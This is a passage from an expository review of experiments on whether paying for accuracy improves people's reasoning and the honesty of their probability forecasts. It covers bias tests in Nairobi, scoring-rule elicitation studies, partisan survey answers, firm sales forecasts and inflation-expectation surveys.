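- Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Here the number depended on the last digit of the student's phone number.
- The Wason selection task asks which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "all the even-numbered cards are green on the other side". People often choose cards that cannot disprove the rule.
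- The Cognitive Reflection Test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10. It costs 5.

Each student took one of these tests without a bonus and a different one with a bonus. The base-rate and Wason tests each had an abstract question and a more intuitive one.

Students with a chance at a $130 bonus spent an average of 72 seconds (39%) longer on each question than those with a chance at $1.30. Students took about as long with a chance at $1.30 as with no bonus. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with changes in percentage points. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gain from raising the bonus to $130.

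| Task | No bonus | $1.30 bonus | Change from $1.30 to $130 | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Wason task, abstract | 12% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Wason task, intuitive | 53% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the Cognitive Reflection Test showed a statistically significant improvement, of about 0.20 standard deviations. On the anchoring questions, moving the irrelevant number from 20 to 80 raised estimates by about 30 at both stake levels. The evidence against a useful gain is strong for the abstract questions but weaker for the intuitive ones, where the intervals include improvements that many employers would pay for.

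Enke and colleagues suggest that more effort helps people reject a tempting answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. Anyone who checks the tempting bat-and-ball answer will find the error, because a 10-shilling ball would mean a 110-shilling bat and a total of 120. The other tasks require an approach that people rarely find by thinking for another minute. At a given stake, students who spent a minute longer on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right.

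Experts expected bonuses to improve performance more than they did. Enke and colleagues told 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how participants had done without a bonus, and asked them to predict the other results for a single $100 prize. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%. They correctly predicted that the biases would persist, but 56% of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high.

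The base-rate task is the most relevant to forecasting because students had to state a probability. In one question, they had to give the chance that a 40-year-old woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. They were told that 1% of women her age have it, and that a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the answer is 8 in 103, or 7.8%. A forecaster who ignored the 1% and said 80% would add about 0.52 to her expected Brier score.

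An economist reasons similarly when she combines how often inflation has reached 4% with what the latest prices suggest. In Nairobi, a bonus of a month's income did not make students better at this kind of reasoning. They earned the bonus if they came within two percentage points of the correct figure, and Enke and colleagues counted answers within five as correct. The larger bonus did not bring answers closer to the correct figure on average either. Grether's earlier experiments, which Camerer and Hogarth review, were slightly more encouraging. Paying $10 for a correct choice cut erroneous responses from 12% to 4%, but people still departed from probability theory in similar ways.

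Unlike the economist, the Nairobi students had no more evidence to gather. The mammogram question gave them all the information they needed, but not the method for working out the answer. In the coin-flipping model of Neyman and colleagues, by contrast, raising the payment a hundredfold cuts a forecaster's typical error by about two thirds, because she can flip the coin more times.

The comparison between no bonus and $1.30 matters more for symbolic stakes, but it is less reliable. Enke and colleagues randomised only the size of the bonus. Every student answered the no-bonus questions first, so by the second half they had some practice with the format and may have been tired. Across all tasks except anchoring, performance was 3.4 percentage points lower without a bonus, but the order of the questions could have produced that difference or hidden a larger one.

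### When pay makes performance worse

Some experiments have found that a very small payment is worse than none. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions like those in an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels, about $17, for taking part. Four groups of 40 then earned nothing extra, 0.1 shekels (about three cents), 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The average score was 28.4 with no extra pay, 23.1 at 0.1 shekels, 34.7 at 1 shekel and 34.1 at 3 shekels, so tripling the payment from 1 shekel to 3 brought no improvement.

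The evidence that the three-cent payment lowered scores is fairly weak. If the payment had no effect, a gap that large between the unpaid group and the three-cent group would arise about 9% of the time. Much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. Eleven students in the three-cent group scored below 16, compared with six in the unpaid group and none in the two better-paid groups. Without those low scorers, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

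Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern, with similarly weak statistical evidence, among pairs of high-school students who collected money for charity. The pairs raised an average of 239 shekels without a commission, 154 with a 1% commission and 219 with a 10% commission. People did not anticipate this pattern in a related experiment, where 53 students stood to earn 1 shekel for every question that someone else answered correctly. 46 of them chose to give up a tenth of their earnings to pay that person three cents per correct answer.

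*Work for Image and Work for Pay* (Dessi and Rustichini, 2011) discusses two possible reasons. A payment may change what people think the activity is for, or it may suggest that the organiser knows the task is hard or boring. Either could affect a forecaster offered three cents for an accurate answer. Points and leaderboards might avoid the problem, since few people would see them as a wage.

Students in Nairobi did no worse when paid $1.30 than when paid nothing, but this isn't a close test of the Haifa result because the payment wasn't insultingly small. Enke and colleagues estimate that it was worth about as much to the students as $23.50 would be in the United States.

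The Haifa scores also support Camerer and Hogarth's emphasis on skill. In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann found that the four groups' median scores differed by at most 13 answers, while individual scores within the two better-paid groups ranged from 16 to 50. They attribute most of that range to ability. They had no separate measure of it, but effort alone seems unlikely to have varied so much among people on the same pay.

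Very large payments may do harm for a different reason. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, reports an experiment from late 2002 in which 87 residents of a rural Indian town played six games of memory, dexterity and problem-solving. Each person was in a group that could win up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and 400 rupees was close to an average month's spending for one person in rural India. The 4-rupee group won 35% of the money available to them, the 40-rupee group won 37%, and the 400-rupee group won only 20%. In one game, players had to fit nine metal pieces into a frame within two minutes to win the full amount. A quarter of the 4-rupee group and a third of the 40-rupee group managed it, but nobody in the 400-rupee group did.

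Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students were worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10 when they could earn up to $300 than when they could earn up to $30. They did better with the larger reward when they only had to press two keys as fast as possible. Ariely and colleagues favour the explanation that excitement or anxiety improves performance up to a point and then interferes with it.

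It is hard to say how far these results apply to forecasting, because none of the tasks involved judging a probability, and several had tight time limits or required a steady hand. The students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes, and nobody used it all. They did slightly worse on the two abstract tasks for $130 than for $1.30, but the difference was not statistically significant. An economist with a week to think about inflation is more like these students. A trader who has to react to news within minutes may be more likely to choke.

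### The average effect of pay

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, combined 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals. To make the estimates comparable, they converted each to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if pay has no effect. The simple average was 0.046, but by one of their estimates, positive and statistically significant results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Most of their methods of correcting for this gave an average of about 0.02.

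In laboratory experiments, the effect was somewhat larger, at 0.07 after correction (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). Effects were not larger in studies that offered more money relative to local spending. This comparison is weaker than the one in Nairobi because the studies also differed in tasks and participants.

Cala and colleagues consider even the laboratory effect weak. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for the Cognitive Reflection Test in Nairobi. An effect this weak could be worth having if it were cheap. A meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues, mostly of laboratory studies in psychology, also found a positive effect but did not correct for selective publication.

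An average over studies of school grades, blood donations, output at work and performance in games can't show how pay affects judgement. If pay helps with some tasks and hurts with others, as Camerer and Hogarth found, the effects can cancel out and leave an average close to zero.

### Thinking harder, doing research and telling the truth

These experiments test only one part of care, which is thinking harder about information already on the page. Students in Nairobi could not take a statistics course before answering or ask a doctor how to read a mammogram. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people whose pay rises outside the laboratory may have time to take classes, seek advice or practise, so short experiments could understate the effect of higher pay. For an hour of reasoning, the evidence suggests that a larger bonus leads people to spend more time but makes them little more accurate.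 It doesn't show whether a larger bonus would persuade the economist to spend a week gathering data, or how much that week would improve her forecast.

The experiments provide even less evidence about honesty, because participants had no obvious reason to give an answer they didn't believe. The economist's employer rewarded her for high forecasts, but nobody rewarded students for overstating the risk of cancer. A student who answered 80% was almost certainly mistaken rather than lying. Students still made that mistake when offered $130, but this doesn't show whether $130 would outweigh a forecaster's concern for her reputation.

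The nearest evidence in Camerer and Hogarth's review comes from choices with no right answer. Cummings, Harrison and Rutström asked people whether they would buy everyday products such as a calculator. When the question was hypothetical, 31% said yes, but only 9% bought when they had to pay. In a study by Forsythe and colleagues, people dividing money with a stranger gave away an average of 48% of an imaginary sum, 28% of a real $5 and 23% of a real $10. Camerer and Hogarth think people present themselves as more generous when it costs them nothing.

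In the sharing experiment, most of the change came with the first $5, which suggests that a small real stake can remove much of this kind of pretence. But keeping up the pretence would have cost those people about a fifth of the money. Exaggerating a forecast by ten points under a Brier-based payment costs an average of only 1% of the maximum, so the same few dollars give a forecaster much less reason to be honest.

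## Laboratory and survey experiments on paying for stated beliefs

The questions in Nairobi tested reasoning, not honesty. Experimenters have tested for misreporting by asking people about dice and coloured balls, where the odds are known, and about political facts that some people have an obvious motive to misstate.

### Ten times the pay for the same dice

Armantier and Treich tested their own theory in June 2009 in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They recruited 301 current and former university students and described 30 events to them, each a possible result of rolling two ten-sided dice, with chances from 3% to 90%. In the simplest events, the dice gave a number from 1 to 100 that had to fall within a range, such as 1 to 25. For each event, participants picked one of 149 pairs of payments, with one amount to be paid if the event happened and the other if it didn't. The pairs followed the quadratic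 rule, so each choice amounted to stating a probability, although the instructions never mentioned probabilities. The experimenter then drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid participants according to their choices for that event.

The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. A second group saw the same payment table with every amount multiplied by ten, and could earn up to about $88, slightly more than a month's starting salary for a university graduate. A third group saw the larger payments but knew they were imaginary, and received a fixed fee of about $6.60, almost exactly what the control group earned on average.

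In all three groups, reports were about right for events near 50% and too close to 50% for the rest. Armantier and Treich measure this bias by the slope of the reports at the point where they match the true chance. A slope of 1 means reports rise one for one with the true chance, and 0 means they don't respond to it. The table gives the slope for the simple events, and the report that their fitted curve implies for an event with an 80% chance. The last four rows describe groups that had the same pay scheme as the control group and also gained from the event itself or could bet on it.

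| Group | Slope | Report for an 80% event |
|---|---|---|
| Control, up to $9 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Ten times the pay | 0.29 | 61% |
| Imaginary pay, fixed fee | 0.90 | 78% |
| $4.40 bonus if the event happens | 0.62 | 69% |
| $17.60 bonus if the event happens | 0.52 | 64% |
| Optional bet that returns double | 0.54 | 69% |
| Optional bet that returns four times the money | 0.50 | 64% |

The larger payment made reports much less honest. Armantier and Treich had expected no difference, because they assumed that relative risk aversion is constant and that people consider the payment apart from their other money. If risk aversion alone explains the results, relative risk aversion must have risen from about 0.5 to about 3 as the payment increased tenfold. For comparison, it is always 1 for someone who values money by its logarithm. People's other money may have contributed, since it makes a small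 payment feel less risky than a large one.

Real pay made people more careful. The random part of their reports had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points with imaginary pay, 11 in the control group, which received real pay, and 10 in the group paid ten times as much. Across ten simple events, people with imaginary pay put neighbouring chances in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with about once for people in the two paid groups.

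Whether the unpaid reports were better depends on how a client would use them. For an event with an 80% chance, the pull and the scatter together add roughly 0.016 to the expected Brier score of a single report in the control group, 0.019 with imaginary pay and 0.047 at ten times the pay. A client who relies on one forecaster would therefore do about as well with the fixed fee as with the $9 payment. A client who averages many reports would do best with the fixed fee, because averaging removes the scatter but not the pull. Near 50%, where there is no pull, the best-paid group was the most accurate.

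The pull was also stronger when the odds were harder to work out. Some events concerned the sum of the two dice, so a 25% chance appeared as "a sum between 2 and 6". The control group's slope fell from 0.74 to 0.49 on these events. Armantier and Treich suggest that people dislike betting on odds they are unsure of. Some participants may also have got the arithmetic wrong, and a person who can't work out the odds might honestly say something close to 50%. In either case, an economist forecasting inflation is less certain of the odds than someone looking at a pair of dice, so her reports may be more compressed than those in the table.

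Participants whose bonus depended on the event lowered their reports, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people, but by less than predicted. With the smaller bonus, their reports should have been accurate at 25% and too low for anything more likely, but they didn't fall below the true probability until about 43%. With the larger bonus, their reports should have been too low at every probability, but they didn't fall below the true probability until 39%.

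Hedging also had a weaker effect than in the theory. Participants who could bet received 2,000 francs (about $4.40) and could stake any part of it on the event. Over a range of true probabilities, they should have adjusted only the bet and kept reporting the same probability. Instead, they bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities than the control group. They used the forecast as partial insurance for the bet, but their reports still rose with the true probability. A client could therefore use the reports to rank events, but couldn't treat them as accurate probabilities.

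### Showing people how the payment works

Paying in chances of a fixed prize solves the problem of risk aversion, but that is not the only problem. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this method, the binarized scoring rule, on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose either a red urn or a blue one. The screen showed participants the chance that it had chosen red, such as 3 in 10, and their first task was to state that chance. The prize was $8, and everyone was told that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning it.

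One group of 60 also saw the numbers behind that promise. When a participant moved the slider to 30%, for example, the screen showed a 51% chance of winning if the urn was red and 91% if it was blue. A second group of 60 did not see these numbers. The group that saw them gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the other group.

The difference came from chances other than 50%. When the true chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, 53% of reports were false with the numbers and 20% were false without them. When it was 50%, the rates were almost the same, at 25% and 24%. In the group with the numbers, the average false report was off by 17 percentage points, and more than half of the false reports on chances other than 50% lay between the truth and 50%.

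The displayed numbers show why. Suppose a participant knows that the chance of red is 80% but reports 70%. If the urn is blue, her chance of the prize rises from 36% to 51%, and if it is red, her chance falls from 96% to 91%. The gain is three times the loss, but red is four times as likely as blue, so her overall chance of the prize falls by one percentage point, worth eight cents. One participant who stayed at 50% explained that "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways".

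Danz and colleagues then varied what participants could see or do:

- A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports on the uneven chances from 53% to 40%, still twice the rate without the numbers.
- A group that learned its chances of winning only after each round began with false reports at 22% and ended at 34%.
- A group that read a short verbal description of the rule, without the table of chances, gave false reports 25% of the time.

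In a separate test, 162 people chose among 11 pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances of winning as in the belief task, but with no mention of reporting a belief. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance, and they erred towards pairs that offered similar chances whichever outcome occurred. The problem therefore lies largely in how people respond to the incentives, since most participants could copy a number from the screen when the incentives were hidden.

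Risk aversion does not seem to explain the false reports in Pittsburgh. Participants who were more averse to risk in other choices were no more likely to give false reports. The same was true when Danz and colleagues ran the comparison online with the quadratic rule, under which displaying the incentives raised false reports from 26% to 39%. Participants in Ouagadougou also had to choose between pairs of payments laid out in a table, so some of the pull there probably came from the same misreading. But misreading a table doesn't explain why multiplying every payment by ten made the pull much stronger, so risk aversion probably played a part too.

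Everyone in the Pittsburgh comparison could win the same $8, so it doesn't directly test the effect of larger prizes. Raising the prize to $80 would not change any number on the screen. A person who misjudges the trade-off between 36% and 51% has no obvious reason to judge it better for $80, unless the larger prize makes her think longer. In Nairobi, thinking longer helped little with unfamiliar problems.

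The display also affected beliefs that people had to work out themselves. After stating the initial chance, participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their reports. When the right answer was neither close to 50% nor certain, participants who saw the numbers on screen reported exactly 50% about 12% of the time, compared with 3% for those who didn't.

Danz and colleagues show how such errors can mislead a researcher. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which people add up numbers against three rivals and then state their chance of having come first. When participants were not shown figures about the incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did, much as in the original study. When participants were shown the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A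 researcher with only the second set of reports might conclude that men and women were equally confident.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This rules out some errors of analysis but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test of the finding in which 140 people at a conference would predict results of the UK National Lottery, whose odds are known exactly. Only 8 took part, and the study's registration lists no results.

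A different payment method, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method, provides some independent support. In this method, a person in effect states the odds at which she would swap a bet on the event for a lottery. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that false reports also rose when participants could see the method's incentives. Participants spent the same time on the task either way, so the extra false reports don't seem to come from working less.

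The participants who saw no numbers still knew that there was a prize and that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning it, so these results don't show that unpaid forecasters are more honest than paid ones. The participants took this promise on trust, and it was true. An organiser can get the same benefit by offering a small payment under a proper rule and leaving out the table, though forecasters might trust the promise less if their money or careers were at risk.

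### Paid and unpaid reports compared

Studies comparing predictions made with and without payment for accuracy give mixed results. Gächter and Renner asked players in a sharing game to predict how much the others would put into a common pot. According to Armantier and Treich, paying for accuracy made those predictions less noisy, which agrees with their own findings in Ouagadougou. Sonnemans and Offerman, however, found no difference between paying by the quadratic rule and paying a flat fee.

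Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, summarise the laboratory studies as finding that paid reports predict people's own behaviour better than unpaid reports, but are no more accurate about the world. One possible explanation is that payment brings reports closer to the beliefs people act on without making those beliefs more accurate. Another is that payment makes people try harder to be consistent.

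Their own experiment, in December 2019, varied how payments were calculated while keeping the amounts roughly similar. They recruited 470 people in the United States through Amazon's online labour market and paid each $1.50 plus a bonus. One group received a flat 20 cents for every belief. The others could earn more by being accurate, and averaged 24 cents with the BDM method and 27 cents with the binarized rule. Participants stated the chances of simple events such as die rolls, how likely a political or historical claim was to be true, and how well other people would answer the same factual questions.

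For the simple events, accuracy was the same on average whether or not pay depended on it, but less-educated participants answered more accurately when they were paid for accuracy. The experiment was only large enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller gain.

Payment had a larger effect on answers to the questions about facts and other people. Participants on the flat fee were the most likely to answer exactly 50%, and those paid by the binarized rule were the least likely. When people paid by that rule moved away from 50%, they moved in the right direction more often. In Pittsburgh, showing participants the same rule's incentives had made answers of 50% more common.

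These results are compatible if people have two reasons for saying 50%. One is that they haven't thought about the question, and a few cents for accuracy may be enough to make them think. The other is that 50% looks like a safe choice once they see the table of payoffs. Burdea and Woon's flat-fee group had no financial reason to think, whereas both Pittsburgh groups did, and the right answer was already on their screens.

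A newer online comparison is less favourable to payment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) gave people information that determined the correct probability, then compared the same two methods, BDM and the binarized rule, with asking without payment for accuracy. Both methods took more time and effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than unpaid answers, and BDM also reduced accuracy, but by less. People who were good with probabilities made fewer errors under BDM, but not under the binarized rule. A summary from the researchers' network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, adds that people who found BDM difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate.

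People seem to be about as honest for a flat fee as for an accuracy payment when a question has a known answer and they have no reason to lie. In the earlier model, this means that the discomfort of misreporting, h, outweighs the temptations. The case for paying for accuracy is stronger when people have to think to form a belief.

### When a false belief is convenient

The urn experiments give people no personal reason to prefer one answer. *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, by Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue, tested whether people excuse their own selfishness by saying that others are selfish too. Participants could make a donation and were asked about other people's gifts. When they were not paid for accuracy, those who gave nothing reported that giving was rare. Offering a simple incentive did not reduce this bias.

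The incentive may have been too weak to outweigh the wish to look good, which would fit the formula s/(2k). The non-donors may instead have come to believe their own excuse, in which case paying them to report their beliefs would not change their answers. They may also have treated their own behavior as evidence of how other people behave, which is not unreasonable. Only the first explanation involves dishonesty in the sense used here, and raising k should help only in that case.

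### Partisan answers to questions of fact

Supporters of rival political parties often answer factual questions differently. When a Republican is president, for example, Republicans tend to rate the economy more highly than Democrats do. They may hold different beliefs, or they may know the less flattering answer and use the survey to cheer for their side. Paying for correct answers should reduce the cheering but leave sincere disagreement in place.

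Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. The gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) used nationally representative surveys about the American economy and found that paying for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties, as did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately.

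This is the clearest evidence that a small stake can get people to answer honestly when they have a motive to misreport. A survey respondent gets little more than a moment's satisfaction from cheering for a party, so s is small and even a modest k can exceed it. The appeal offered no money and still had an effect, which suggests that many respondents didn't treat the question as factual until someone asked them to.

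The structure of these payments also helps. Suppose a respondent thinks her party's favoured answer has a 20% chance of being correct and another answer has a 60% chance. If a correct answer earns $1, giving the party's answer costs her 40 cents on average. That is far more than a ten-point exaggeration would cost under a Brier-based payment of the same size, so the success of these payments doesn't show that paying a forecaster the same amount would stop her from shading her probabilities to please an employer.

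Later work found a smaller effect. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid respondents for correct answers and let them look up information first. Cheering inflated the gap between the parties only modestly, and payment did not change which sources each side preferred. They conclude that most of the disagreement was sincere. If so, larger payments for honesty would not remove it, although they might persuade some people to consult better sources.

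Even when payment closes the gap, the new answers need not be what people believe. A respondent who distrusts official statistics may think that unemployment is 10%, expect the researcher to mark 5% as correct, and choose 5% to earn the dollar. The payments for "don't know" point to a related problem. If people who answered confidently for free, or guessed for money, prefer a small sure payment to their chance of being right, many of their answers did not reflect firm beliefs. In an online survey, payment also gives people a reason to look up the answer and report what they just learned. Researchers could not tell from the results whether people had become more careful or more honest.

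This ambiguity is smaller if the question names the source that will settle it. A forecaster asked whether the official report will show inflation of at least 4% can distrust the report and still honestly forecast what it will show. If the question is only whether prices will rise by at least 4%, she has to choose between reporting her belief about prices and predicting what the organiser will count as correct, and a larger payment pushes her towards predicting the organiser's answer.

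## Field experiments and expert panels forecasting real events

A business owner forecasting next quarter's sales cannot look up the answer, as a survey respondent can when asked for the unemployment rate. She can study her accounts or guess, and she may also prefer to predict a good quarter. Paying her for accuracy could therefore affect both how carefully she forecasts and how honestly she reports.

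Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested the effect of increasing that payment. They worked with a US payments company that could later compare each forecast with the sales it had processed. Between 2019 and 2024 they collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 firms. The median firm had two employees, and the respondent was nearly always the founder or chief executive.

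### Rewards from nothing to $400

Owners received a flat fee of $50 for their first survey and $25 for each later one. They normally earned another $25 if their forecast for the next three months came within 10% of actual sales. Only 18% of forecasts came that close, and the average forecast was 16% too high.

In three of the ten rounds, Bloom and colleagues randomly varied the accuracy reward. A quarter of the owners were offered no reward, a quarter could earn the usual $25, and the rest could earn between $50 and $400. The table shows the results for the 6,260 forecasts in those rounds. Each error is divided by the average of forecast and actual sales, which limits the influence of very small firms.

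| Outcome | With no reward | Change per extra $100 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the forecast question | 51 seconds | +14.5 seconds | 1.4 |
| Average optimism | 10.9% | −1.9 points | 0.7 |
| Forecasts within 10% of sales | 16.1% | +0.9 points | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error | 0.610 | −0.009 | 0.010 |
| Sales outside the owner's own range | 36.0% | +0.5 points | 0.5 |

Owners took the larger rewards seriously. Those who could earn $300 or more spent about 110 seconds on the question, roughly twice as long as those who could earn nothing, and gave fewer round numbers.

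A $400 reward raised the share of successful forecasts by only about 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 6 points. By these estimates, raising the reward from $25 to $400 costs the organiser about $75 more per forecast, or roughly $2,200 for each additional success.

Average optimism fell much more, by around three quarters at $400. Bloom and colleagues report that rewards of $25 to $50 removed more than half of it, and that almost none remained above $200. The trend is well established, but the estimates for individual reward levels are rough. Each of the eight higher levels had only about 390 forecasts, and errors varied so widely that chance could easily move the average for one level by 7 points. The comparison between $0 and $25 uses about 1,560 forecasts at each level and still has a margin of error of about 5 points.

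### Why less optimism brought so little accuracy

Average optimism accounted for only about 2% of the mean squared error (0.109² = 0.012, out of 0.610). Most of the error came from individual forecasts that were far too high or far too low. Larger rewards lowered forecasts by a similar amount across the range of errors, so they made optimistic forecasts more accurate and pessimistic ones less accurate.

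In the coin-flipping model of Neyman and colleagues, multiplying the payment by sixteen halves the typical error, which would cut the mean squared error by three quarters. The step from $25 to $400, also a sixteenfold increase, cut the mean squared error by an estimated 6%, and the confidence interval rules out a cut of more than about 18%. Research can't remove every surprise in sales, so the cut should be smaller than three quarters. But a second experiment showed that the owners could still have learned useful things.

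In that experiment, Bloom and colleagues asked a random half of the owners to open their account dashboard, a free page showing their past sales, before forecasting. This took about 45 seconds. It raised the success rate by 2 percentage points, about as much as an extra $220 in rewards, and cut the mean squared error by 14%. Unlike the rewards, it reduced both large overestimates and large underestimates.

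An owner with $400 at stake could therefore expect to gain about $8 by spending less than a minute on the dashboard. Few owners seem to have realised this. Those who had opened it when asked forecast no better in the next round, which suggests that they didn't go back to it unprompted. Owners who had received no help would also have succeeded about 2 percentage points more often if they had repeated last quarter's sales as their forecast.

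Overconfidence is a likely reason. In one round, owners put their own chance of success at 63% on average, more than three times the real figure. An owner who thinks she already knows the answer doesn't expect research to improve her forecast much, so even a large payment gives her little reason to do it.

The uniform shift also suggests that forecasts improved because owners were more honest, rather than because they took more care. If owners had used the extra minute to gather information, the largest errors in both directions should have shrunk, as they did with the dashboard. Instead, owners seem to have lowered forecasts they knew were optimistic. Bloom and colleagues suggest that optimism helps owners motivate themselves and their staff, and that they can put it aside when they are paid for accuracy. The improvement disappeared by the next round, which fits a change in what owners were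 willing to say better than a lasting gain in skill.

The all-or-nothing form of the reward probably accounts for little of the change in forecasts. It favours the most likely sales figure, whereas an unpaid owner might state an average that allows for an occasional excellent quarter, so paid owners could have given lower forecasts because they were answering a slightly different question. But when Bloom and colleagues also asked owners for a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, the most likely figure, the median and the average were usually close together.

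### The same expected pay, with and without a stake

The sales experiment paid owners a flat fee plus an accuracy payment that varied in size, so owners with larger rewards also expected to earn more in total. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) held expected pay constant and changed only whether it depended on accuracy.

In a September 2024 study, 1,000 Americans recruited through the survey website Prolific forecast inflation over the next year. They first gave a single number, then saw the latest projections from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, and finally divided 100% probability among ten ranges of possible inflation. Everyone received $2 immediately and a second payment a year later, when the official inflation figure would be available.

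The control group's second payment was a flat $4. For the other three groups, it depended on accuracy. Drobot and colleagues used past errors in a similar Federal Reserve survey to set a formula that would pay about $4 on average. One group was paid for the accuracy of the single number, another for the accuracy of the ranges, and the third for one of the two, chosen at random. All four groups waited equally long for their money, so impatience cannot explain a difference between them.

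The next table gives the results for the single number. The last column, calculated from the study's statistical model, shows how many answers were among the 10% of all answers furthest from zero.

| What the second payment depended on | Average forecast | Standard deviation | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat $4) | 5.5% | 24.9 | 14% |
| The ranges only | 6.8% | 22.6 | 12% |
| One of the two, at random | 2.7% | 19.3 | 9% |
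| The single number | 2.8% | 14.3 | 5% |

The first two groups had no stake in the single number and together averaged 6.1%. The other two did have a stake and averaged 2.7%, a difference of 3.4 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 6 points). Professional forecasters at the time expected about 2.1%.

Expected pay was equal across the groups, so those with a stake probably didn't try harder out of gratitude for higher pay or because higher pay made the task seem more important. The difference should therefore come from how the payment was structured. However, the match was imperfect because the formula offered up to $10, which some participants may have found more impressive than a certain $4, even though many of them would probably earn less.

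The averages make the change look larger than it was for most people. The median forecast fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The payment mainly reduced the number of extreme answers, which matters much more to a central bank that averages the replies than to one that uses the median.

Several other results suggest that participants were more careful when accuracy payments were at stake. People who could earn one for the single number spent one to two minutes longer on a survey that took the control group about nine and a half minutes. They gave a whole number 77% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. The strongest evidence comes from a question about inflation over the past year, which carried no accuracy payment for anyone. Inflation had been about 2.5%, and the average error fell from about 17 percentage points to 9 when participants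 could earn a payment for the forecast on the same page. They had no obvious reason to lie about past inflation, so the smaller error probably came from reading and thinking more carefully.

Some participants may have looked for the answer elsewhere. In a follow-up survey of 514 new participants in March 2025, 15% of those paid for accuracy admitted consulting a source, compared with 8% of those paid a flat fee. That gap is too small to explain most of the change, unless many people consulted a source and didn't admit it.

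The follow-up also compared forecasts with spending plans, to see whether accuracy payments brought answers closer to the beliefs people act on. Drobot and colleagues found a link between forecasts and spending plans for participants with a stake and none for those without. But the estimates were 0.22 (standard error 0.12) and 0.11 (standard error 0.08), so the link could easily be equally strong in both groups, which makes this weak evidence about honesty.

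The group paid for one of its two forecasts, chosen at random, had half as much at stake on its single-number forecast as the group whose single number always counted. The two groups' average forecasts were almost the same. The group with the smaller stake gave somewhat more extreme answers (9% compared with 5%), but this difference was only marginally significant. As in the sales experiment, having a stake at all seems to have mattered more than doubling it.

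### Did the formulas themselves narrow the answers?

Neither formula was a proper scoring rule for everything the participants believed. For the ranges, Drobot and colleagues paid $10 times the probability that a participant had given to the range containing actual inflation. As in the earlier contest example, a participant expects to earn the most under this rule by putting 100% on the range she thinks most likely, however unsure she is. Narrower answers are therefore not necessarily better.

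Drobot and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not favour honesty. They chose it because it is easy to explain, citing Danz and colleagues' finding that people often respond badly to proper rules when they see the details. Simplicity may well help people who never notice that they could earn more by overstating their confidence, but the experiment can't show how many noticed.

This objection does not apply to the fall from 6.1% to 2.7%, which was in the single-number forecast. Participants gave that forecast before they reached the ranges, and it was paid under a different formula. A perfect forecast earned $10, and each percentage point of error halved the payment, so a miss of two points earned $2.50.

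Drobot and colleagues describe this second formula as rewarding people for giving their median expectation. That is true if a person thinks outcomes become steadily less likely the further they are from one central value, at the same rate above and below it, but it is not true in general. Suppose a participant thinks inflation has a 45% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 4%, and a 25% chance of being 10%. Her median is 4% and her average is 4.6%. The table compares what she can expect to earn from three answers.

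| Her answer | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| 2%, the most likely value | $5.26 |
| 4%, the median | $4.16 |
| 4.6%, the average | $2.78 |

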